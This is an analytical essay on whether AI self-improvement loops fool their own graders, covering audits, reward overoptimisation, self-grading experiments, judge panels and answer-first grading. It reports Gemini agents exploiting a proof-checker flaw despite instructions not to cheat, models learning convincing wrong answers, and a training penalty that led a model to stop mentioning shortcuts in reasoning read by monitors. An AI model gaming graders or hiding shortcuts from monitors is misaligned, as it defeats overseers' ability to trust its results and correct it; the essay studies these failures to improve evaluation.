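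Secrecy is a weaker argument for keeping evaluation in-house. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may contain dangerous details, so a developer has good reason not to publish it. But Anthropic showed METR material that it would not publish. Secrecy justifies limiting what auditors can publish, but it justifies limiting what they can see only in the most sensitive cases.

An outside auditor's main advantage is having less to lose from an unwelcome result, but this helps only if the developer can't suppress the result. Audit terms vary a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review of another part of the August report, was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report.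 The November assessment drew on far more evidence and could publish a smaller share of it. Deep access and full publication may be hard to combine, although in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR saw the companies' internal models and reported few important redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

All these audits were voluntary. An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first such state law. A legal duty prevents a developer from skipping an audit that might go badly, but the auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays it. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that pollution auditors of industrial plants reported more truthfully when they were assigned at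 random, were paid from a central fund and had their work checked.

Blinding can remove some of the remaining opportunities for influence. Chatbot Arena hides the model's identity from voters, and private leaderboards such as Scale AI's hide test material from developers. An evaluator could do both by collecting answers to secret questions and removing the developers' names before grading. But secret questions make the evaluator harder to check, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. Blinding is also of little use for an assessment like METR's, where the evaluators have to know whose records they are reading.

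## What happens when a loop optimises against its grader

Between outside audits, a loop has only its own grader to go by. The usual reason for expecting evaluator capture is this argument:

1. The grader makes systematic errors.
2. The loop keeps the changes that the grader accepts.
3. Changes that exploit the errors are easier to find than changes that improve quality.
4. So changes that exploit the errors accumulate, and the score stops measuring quality.

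Few people would dispute that graders make systematic errors. Almost by definition, a loop keeps what its grader accepts, although a cost limit or a human reviewer may block some changes. It is much less certain that errors are easier to exploit than quality is to improve, because the difficulty of each varies from task to task.

Exploiting a flaw in a grader can be much easier than solving the task. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical problems, including some unproved conjectures. The agents solved 37 in the first hour. One of them then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and other agents learned of it through a shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the program suddenly began accepting proofs of the remaining problems. The researchers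 had told the agents not to cheat, and only 14 per cent of them used the flaw. But the agents that used it were working on problems that all 100 had failed to prove in an hour, whereas real proofs of the first 37 had been easy enough to find.

Most graders accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so selection should favour right answers as well as convincing errors. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are wrong but convincing, and the grader accepts 90 per cent of these and 45 per cent of other wrong answers. If each round's answers resemble those accepted in the round before, the ratio of convincing errors to other errors doubles each round. Right answers, which the grader might accept 95 per cent of the time, should spread slightly faster. But if the model can't learn to solve more problems from its training, it can still learn to make its wrong answers more convincing, and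 the score then rises while accuracy stays the same. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in this way.

Researchers first measured the effect carefully with reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For the method of picking the best of several answers, the large model's score roughly followed

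R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, α is the initial rate of gain and β is the rate at which the gain erodes. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The "truth" in this experiment was itself a model's score, so it could not reveal errors that the large model passed on to its imitators.

### Self-play with a hidden answer key

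*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a self-improvement loop against known correct answers. In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, then graded each answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model to produce more of the accepted kind. The updated model then repeated the process once.

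A separate program compared the model's final answers on 1,319 other problems with the benchmark's solutions. Its results were never used in prompts or training. As noted earlier, the pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. These figures are averages over three runs.

Before any training, the judge passed 72 per cent of answers when only 21 per cent were right, so about 51 points of the final 73.5-point gap already existed. Self-play added the other 23 or so, which a developer watching the pass rate would have taken for progress.

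The same weights wrote and graded the answers, so Zhou checked whether training had only made the judge more lenient. The check used the judge from before self-play to grade the new answers to 128 problems. This judge accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers written before self-play and 89 per cent of those written afterwards, so the answers themselves had changed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 44 to 93 per cent. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic, and many also passed judges from other companies.

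Zhou then ran a control that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not change, so the judge, rather than the training method, caused the inflation.

The control also allows a rough comparison of the two ways to raise the score. Even with a perfect grader, the loop could gain only 3 points of real improvement, while with a faulty one it gained 14 points of false improvement, so exploiting the grader's errors was clearly easier here. But little real improvement was available from the start, so the experiment can't show what would happen in a loop where a good grader could add 30 points.

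### How large the gap can get

The size of the gap follows from the grader's two error rates. Let a be the candidate's accuracy, FPR the grader's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then

p = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR,

and subtracting a from both sides gives

p − a = (1 − a)FPR − a × FNR.

The gap is the number of wrong answers that pass minus the number of right answers that fail, as a share of all answers. Before self-play, 1,000 of Qwen3-4B's answers would include about 209 right and 791 wrong. The judge accepted 65.1 per cent of the wrong ones, or about 515, and rejected about 8 of the right ones. The initial gap was therefore about 507 answers in 1,000, or 51 percentage points.

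The gap can never exceed 1 − a, because FPR can't exceed 1 and FNR can't fall below 0. This ceiling holds for any grader, since no pass rate exceeds 100 per cent, so no result could falsify it, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. Zhou also states the ceiling in terms of accuracy before training, and that version could fail if training made the model worse. How close a loop comes to the ceiling is the informative part.

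| Model and task | Accuracy before self-play | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

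At high accuracy, the gap can be small even when the grader is poor. In the run with reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small only because there were fewer of them. The ceiling limits how much false progress a loop can show, but a loop that starts at 84 per cent can make real progress only on the remaining 16 per cent, where this judge would be wrong about half the time.

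### The best of sixteen programs

Selection can widen the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true rate, even without training. Zhou had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judge them all. For each problem, a selection rule picked one of the programs that the judge preferred, and hidden unit tests checked whether it worked. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 points when there was only one program per problem to choose from, and by 58.8 points when there were 16. The share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

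Part of this widening is automatic, because the judge needs to accept only one of the 16 programs, and almost any judge that sometimes accepts faulty programs will find something to accept on most problems. The two-point gain in quality is smaller than the judge's results in a related test would suggest. In that test, it accepted about 88 per cent of working programs and 45 per cent of faulty ones. At those rates, a little over 40 per cent of all accepted programs should work, but only 29 per cent of the selected programs did. The likely reason is that working programs cluster on the easier problems, where almost any choice would do, while on many hard problems all 16 programs are faulty and the judge can only choose the most convincing one.

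### Runs with little or no inflation

The 20 per cent accuracy in the main experiment is artificially low. Qwen3-4B solves about 93 per cent of these problems when it works them out. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning and asking only for an answer and a short trace. Zhou also limited the judge's replies to 256 tokens, which left little room to check the arithmetic. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 76 to 88 per cent and the gap after self-play was only 9 to 12 points. The coding experiment is a better guide to ordinary loops, because the model reasoned freely there and still failed on most problems.

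A strict grader also leaves the model less to exploit. When Llama-3.1-8B both wrote and graded the answers, it initially accepted only 13 per cent of its wrong ones, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy widened much less than Qwen's did.

The result also depends on chance. Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65 per cent to between 81 and 86 per cent, while accuracy stayed near 24 per cent. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly, and the judge accepted no more wrong answers than before. A developer who ran the loop only once could easily have concluded that it was safe. The three inflated runs also produced longer answers, whereas the convincing errors in the Qwen experiment were shorter, so a rule against only long answers, or only short ones, would have missed one of the two problems.

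### Training on majority votes

A loop can do without a judge by treating the model's most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. A model's answers tend to agree more when they are right, so this reward is at first a reasonable measure of correctness.

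Accuracy on separate competition problems initially rose about as fast as when training on the correct answers, and it peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy. On two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of training on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its 32 attempts at a problem all agreed, so they all earned the reward.

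This failure is more complete than the one in Zhou, where accuracy stayed flat. It resembles Wahi's empty prompt, which also earned a better score by giving every case the same rating. Because the reward measures only agreement, a model can earn it most reliably by ignoring the question.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. They tuned each one separately, and nearly every setting eventually got worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. Their explanation is that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full update against a majority-vote reward changes it to

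p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. In other words, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 3, an answer that starts at 40 per cent goes to 67, 86 and then 95 per cent. Real training steps move only part of this distance, but in the same direction. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula.

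He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model kept its first answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

How each reward fails follows from how it is calculated. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give less than 0.0001, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards average the model's certainty over the tokens. Repeating a predictable phrase raises that average, so the model learned to repeat itself.

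### Why some self-rewarding loops improve

Models can also improve substantially when trained on rewards they generate themselves. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the collapse to a single answer by rewarding the steps of a solution as well as its result. At each step, their method checks which of several candidate answers has the highest probability under the model. A solution scores well if its final answer is the most probable at the majority of steps and no other answer is the most probable near the end. Trained this way, Llama-3.2-3B solved 51.2 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 51.8 per cent after a standard method of training on correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B reached 68.2 per cent, better than two methods that used correct answers, although it reached 65.4 per cent with good prompting alone.

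Success depends heavily on what the model knew beforehand. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting produced lasting gains only for models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved at science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, and rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting. Llama-3.2-3B learned from majority votes after the researchers first trained it on worked reasoning. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. Strengthening a model's preferences improves it if the preferred answers are mostly right, which is also He's explanation of the early gains.

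Difficulty has a similar effect. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, it improved through three passes over the data and became about as accurate as one trained on the correct answers to the whole set. They could identify the easy problems without an answer key by measuring how often the model's attempts agreed.

For a loop to build on an error, the error must also be useful on more than one problem. Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to some of their 2,048 training problems with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often. The grader therefore shared the model's errors on those problems, and the easiest way to earn the reward was to repeat them. Qwen models still kept their gains in mathematics and science with as many as 70 per cent of the answers corrupted. Llama models, and a Qwen model working on unfamiliar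 graph puzzles, deteriorated once half the answers were corrupted.

A likely explanation for this apparent counterexample to the argument for capture is that the wrong answers had nothing in common. Learning that the answer to one problem is 17 doesn't increase the reward on the next, whereas a convincing layout, or a habit of always answering 0, is rewarded on every problem. Another result from Shafayat and colleagues fits this explanation. When they used fixed labels, taken from the original model's majority answers, training remained stable and accuracy reached a similar level. These labels contained all the original model's mistakes, but giving the same answer to every problem no longer produced a high reward.

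Small training sets may be safe for a related reason. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on majority votes for 32 or 128 problems did not cause collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. They suggest that on a small set the model memorises individual answers without changing its general behaviour. Even when almost all the majority answers to 32 problems were wrong, accuracy on other problems rose. A real gain on a held-out test is therefore no evidence that the grader was right.

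Self-grading also works better where checking is easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. In experiments by He and colleagues, models graded their own Countdown solutions. Around step 200, the grades became less accurate as the model began to exploit the grader, but they then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. One instruction-tuned model went from solving just over 60 per cent of puzzles to more than 80 per cent. The base version of that model improved with only one of the two grading prompts tested, so the grader's instructions mattered even on an easily checked task.

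The simplest protection is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, and that they could locate the peak using correct answers to just 1 per cent of the training problems. They could not have located it from the reward, which was still rising.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Optimisation can also spoil a monitoring signal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code written to pass a test without solving the task. In an October 2026 post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to this reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

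Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the fullest figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

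Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the total rose by 26 per cent, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because features associated with shortcuts are not a count of shortcuts, but it suggests that the 61 per cent fall in vocabulary greatly overstates any improvement and would have misled anyone who judged the penalty by what the model wrote.

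In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it affected how often the model took them, since shortcuts might have become more common in ordinary training anyway. A grader that reads the reasoning rewards a model both for solving a hard task honestly and for not mentioning a shortcut, and the second is much easier.

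In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi says that Google now avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, but thinks indirect pressure may still be making the reasoning harder to monitor. A developer can create such pressure without penalising the model, by repeatedly comparing versions and keeping the one that triggers the fewest alarms. The monitor then becomes part of the selection process, and the chosen version may only be the one that writes least about its shortcuts.

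## Second models, panels and graders that answer first

A second grader may reject an answer that exploits the first grader's errors, so adding one is an obvious defence. The second grader can be the same model in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the answer. It can be another model, from the same family or a different one. Or it can use another method, such as solving the problem before reading the candidate's solution. These options remove different errors, though developers often call all of them independent.

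### A fresh context

A model may overlook a mistake only because the mistake appears in its own reply. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and let the model continue. A model that corrects only the user's mistake must have had the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

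1 − (success rate after its own mistake) / (success rate after the user's mistake),

where success means reaching the right answer despite the mistake. If a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the user made the mistake and 20 per cent when it seems to have made the mistake itself, the blind spot is 75 per cent. Across 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering, the average was 64.5 per cent.

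Tsui traces the effect to training data in which people rarely correct themselves halfway through an answer. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Reasoning models, which learn from many examples of self-correction, had little or no blind spot, so a fresh session should help today's reasoning models less than other models.

The inserted mistakes also make a fresh context look more useful than it is. When Tsui took uncorrected mistakes that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Inserted mistakes are often ones the model would never make, while its real mistakes are more likely to come from gaps in its knowledge or ability, which a new session doesn't fill.

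Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a similarly small benefit in reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviewers looked for the errors, and Song scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were correct. Claude scored 27.1 per cent in the original session and 28.6 per cent in a fresh one, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than the review in a fresh session.

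### A different model

Song also had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the same work. Two fresh Claude sessions both found 52 per cent of the errors that either found. This overlap was 46 per cent between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37 per cent between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. So changing the model changed which errors the reviewer found, though two sessions of the same model already differed a good deal.

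In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7 per cent, while two Claude reviews found 64, or 42.7 per cent. The mixed pair may have found more because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Claude and GPT-5.4 were also not independent reviewers, because they both missed 65 of the 150 errors, and two independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54.

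The measurements are also rough. The material was in Korean, and the program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords. Twenty of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of their correct findings and so exaggerated the mixed pair's advantage.

A weak second model did not help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 24.0 per cent, lower than Claude scored when reviewing its own work in the original session. Different reviewers also raise different false alarms. About 9 per cent of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these were claims that a feature or tool Claude had mentioned did not exist. In a self-improvement loop, such a grader could reject a sound change because the change uses software the grader does not recognise.

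GitHub has built products on the idea that different models detect different faults. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes a tool in which GPT-5.4 reviews the plans and code of a Claude model. GitHub reported that this closed 74.7 per cent of the performance gap between Claude Sonnet and the larger Claude Opus. Like Song's main comparison, this result does not show how much of the benefit comes from using a different model and how much from using a strong one.

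A later test is fairer because it held the budget constant. Running one model several times also helps, so a comparison with a single cheap run would have overstated the benefit of adding a second model. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), at $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2 per cent of critical bugs, about five points more than the 61.3 per cent caught by the best arrangement with one model.

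How much a second model can add depends partly on how the developer combines the reviews. GitHub's cheapest tier uses four reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them raise the same issue, which can discard a bug that only one reviewer saw. Pooling all the objections keeps that bug, but it also keeps every false alarm. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 10 per cent of sound changes, a gate that requires all three to approve will reject 27 per cent of sound changes. The more expensive tiers have another reviewer check the objections. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but a separate file showed that the app already handled this. The checking reviewer could settle the question because it had read that new evidence, which is a better reason to trust it than the fact that it is another model.

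Different models' findings can overlap very little. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, the security firm Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three software packages, and all three flagged only one of the 121 potential flaws. Echo ran each model only once, so we don't know how much three runs of the same model would have overlapped. It also left many of the findings untested, and any of these that only one model reported may be real flaws the others missed or false alarms.

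### Why a unanimous panel can still fail

A loop can require several judges to approve each answer. If three judges each accept half the wrong answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 12.5 per cent of wrong answers will get past all three. Zhou gives an inequality that explains why real panels usually do worse.

Suppose every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Call this plausibility s, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer of plausibility s. Zhou assumes that qᵢ never falls as s rises, and that the judges' remaining errors are independent once s is fixed. The false-positive rate of a panel of three that must be unanimous is then

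E[q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃,

where E is the average over all wrong answers and FPRᵢ is judge i's own false-positive rate. The panel can equal the product of the separate rates but never beat it.

For example, suppose half of the wrong answers are polished and half are clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 90 per cent of the polished ones and 10 per cent of the clumsy ones, or 50 per cent overall. All three will accept 72.9 per cent of the polished answers and 0.1 per cent of the clumsy ones. That is 36.5 per cent overall, nearly three times the 12.5 per cent expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A majority vote would accept 50 per cent, the same as a single judge. If the candidate then learns to make all its wrong answers polished, a unanimous panel will accept 72.9 per cent of them and a majority vote 97.2 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single judge.

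Zhou extends the argument to every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. Under any such rule, making a wrong answer more plausible never lowers its chance of passing. The argument depends on all the judges responding to the same thing. A judge that recalculated the result could reject a polished answer that the others accept, and a panel that included such a judge could do better than the inequality allows.

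Zhou tested this with the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training on its own verdicts in the self-play experiment. Larger Qwen models and judges from other model families graded these answers. The panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma accepted an answer only if all three did.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
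| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| The same panel if its errors were independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

Qwen3-4B was trained only on its own verdicts, but every judge became easier to fool, Llama the least. These results come from one run. The average over three runs was worse, with the panel accepting 65 per cent of wrong answers after self-play.

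The last two rows show that correlated errors were the panel's main problem only before self-play, when they nearly doubled its false-positive rate. After self-play, even a panel of independent judges with the same individual rates would have had a false-positive rate of 47 per cent. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge being easy to fool, and finding judges with less correlated errors would not have fixed the panel.

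The panel was also hardly better than Llama alone. After self-play, it accepted about 64 per cent of right answers and 55 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 65 and 57 per cent for Llama. With about 20 per cent of the answers right to begin with, only about 22 per cent of those the panel accepted would be right.

Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the training reward. On a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56 to 85 per cent. This is probably because an error that only one judge accepts gets no reward from a unanimous panel, so training favours errors that judges in general accept. Training on a panel's verdict can therefore make judges outside the panel less reliable, including those the developer meant to keep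 for an audit.

Using only a judge from another model family helped somewhat. When Llama graded Qwen's answers during training, the final gap between pass rate and accuracy was about 40 points, compared with 61 when Qwen graded itself. But Llama was stricter from the start, so the difference in family may not explain the smaller gap. The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much. In Zhou's coding experiment, where a judge picks the best of 16 programs, Llama's pass rate was 11 points below the true rate with strict instructions and 72 points above it with lenient ones.

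Panels work better on answers that no loop has optimised. On ordinary faulty programs, three judges separately accepted 44.5, 60.0 and 25.7 per cent, and all three accepted the same 16.4 per cent. That is 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, but well below the best judge's 25.7 per cent.

### Eight reviewers worth fewer than three people

Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared human reviewers with panels of up to eight AI models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, but all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors.

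A standard formula shows how correlation can shrink a panel in this way. If n reviewers are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers, a correlation of 0.24 gives about 3.0 and a correlation of 0.33 gives about 2.4. Adding more reviewers does little, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.33, even a thousand models would be worth only about three independent reviewers. This is a simplification, since human reviewers' errors are correlated too.

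The weakness is in the panel rather than in the individual reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a study by King and Worthington in which three former journal editors preferred a single AI review to a human one in 87 per cent of comparisons, although they saw only ten pairs.

Between them, the eight models also failed to mention 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot, because people also overlook each other's points. As Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out, the measure gives no credit for problems that only the models noticed, and the study as a whole measures agreement with people's judgements, which can be wrong.

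After the panel's models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Perfil's *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre sí* (2026) reports a possible reason from a study led by the University of Buenos Aires. In some groups of similar AI judges, those that started with the right answer were more likely to switch than those that started with the wrong one. A panel should therefore record each verdict before its members see the others'.

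Wei and colleagues also had nine models make the final decision on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2 per cent of papers when they read AI reviews, but on only 5.8 per cent when they read human reviews. Part of this difference is expected, because the conference had based its decisions on the human reviews.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found much less agreement between models. The rank correlation between different models' ratings of the same 150 papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Some models rated 80 to 99 per cent of the papers as at least a weak accept, and others only 7 to 17 per cent. But judges that disagree on ratings can still share errors. Two judges can differ in strictness, and vary at random from paper to paper, yet both overlook the same flaw in a proof. If a loop requires every judge to approve, differences in strictness may also leave the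 decision almost entirely to the strictest judge.

Disagreement among a panel's members also cannot reveal the errors they all share. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and checked how often the judge related to a given AI reviewer disagreed with the other two. On average, the judges did not favour the reviewers they were related to. However, if all three had favoured the same style of writing, they would have voted together and the check would not have detected the shared bias.

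### Making the grader answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy keeps the same model as judge but requires it to write down its own answer before it uses the candidate's. The judge accepts the candidate's answer only if the two match exactly.

As noted earlier, a grader that solves the question itself accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. If its answer really doesn't depend on the candidate's, its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the share of those problems that it gets wrong:

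FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on problems that the candidate got wrong).

It makes no difference how convincing the candidate's answer looks. Qwen3-4B solves about 93 per cent of the school mathematics problems when it can reason, so Zhou puts the limit at about 7 per cent.

Telling the judge to work out the answer wasn't enough to achieve this. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers when told to solve the problem independently and reject when uncertain. This is so far above 7 per cent that the candidate's answer must have influenced the judge's. When the judge had to write its own answer first, with the candidate's still in view, the rate fell to 1.2 per cent. That test used only 128 problems, so 1.2 per cent is about one wrong answer. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the candidate's answers, it again accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers,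 and it accepted 97 per cent of right ones. Llama improved similarly, accepting 3.5 per cent of wrong answers.

The method also prevented false progress when it was used as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and in three runs with a Gemma candidate the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5 per cent. However, accuracy hardly changed in either case.

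These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the candidate had to answer without reasoning, which gave the grader a large advantage. In the Gemma runs, the answer-first judge could also reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement there may come from the extra space to reason.

In most loops, the candidate would be allowed to reason too. Suppose candidate and grader are the same model and solve 80 per cent of problems under the same conditions. The other 20 per cent are problems the model finds hard, so it might solve only 30 per cent of them on a second attempt. The false-positive rate could then be as high as 70 per cent, depending on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. Answering first stops a convincing solution from influencing the grader, but it doesn't prevent mistakes the grader would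 make anyway. A different model is more useful here than in an ordinary panel, because the result depends on whether it makes the same mistakes when it solves the problem, not on whether it finds the candidate's mistakes convincing.

Answering first doesn't help a grader that can't solve the task. In the coding experiment, when Qwen3-1.7B committed to its own solution first, the gap between its pass rate and the true rate widened from 58.8 to 63.7 points. Its solutions were mostly wrong, so they were a poor basis for judging other solutions. For Qwen3-8B, committing first reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points, about the same as the 22.5-point gap for a 14-billion-parameter judge.

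The remaining gap is much larger than in mathematics, probably in part because two correct programs rarely match line by line. The judge has to decide whether a different program is also correct, and can again be swayed by how plausible it looks. The problem is worse in open-ended work. Two good essays on one subject may share hardly a sentence, so a grader that required a match would reject nearly everything, and one that allowed a loose match would again be judging by appearance. Zhou suggests having the grader commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but has not tried it.

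Answering first can also lead a grader to underrate models stronger than itself, as Kim and colleagues found with judges that used their own answers as the key. A grader that solves 30 per cent of a set of hard problems and requires an exact match with its own answers will reject about 70 per cent of a perfect candidate's answers.

### Whether a model's approval is circular

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that no amount of this engineering solves the underlying problem. They call it "semantic laundering" when a poorly supported claim gains authority just by passing through a trusted interface. For example, an AI agent might consult a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model. The tool returns "high risk", and the software records this guess as it would a sensor reading.

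They prove that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions:

1. The system treats the agent's claims and its tools' outputs as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool's output as an observation, whatever the tool does.
3. Claims generated by a language model can affect how much confidence the system places in other claims.

The system can then wrongly count one model's claim as an observation that supports another model's claim. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that using a model as a judge is unsound in such a system, and that a stronger model would not help. They propose labeling tools by what they do. A database query or a sensor provides observations of the world, a sorting program computes something from observations, and a language model only generates claims, which the system should never count as observations.

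The proof describes a real fault, and Zhou's panel resembles it, since three models endorsed wrong answers without checking anything. But the argument assumes too quickly that two claims of the same type come from the same process. Two people may both testify about an accident, but the second adds a good deal if she saw it herself and little if she is repeating what the first told her.

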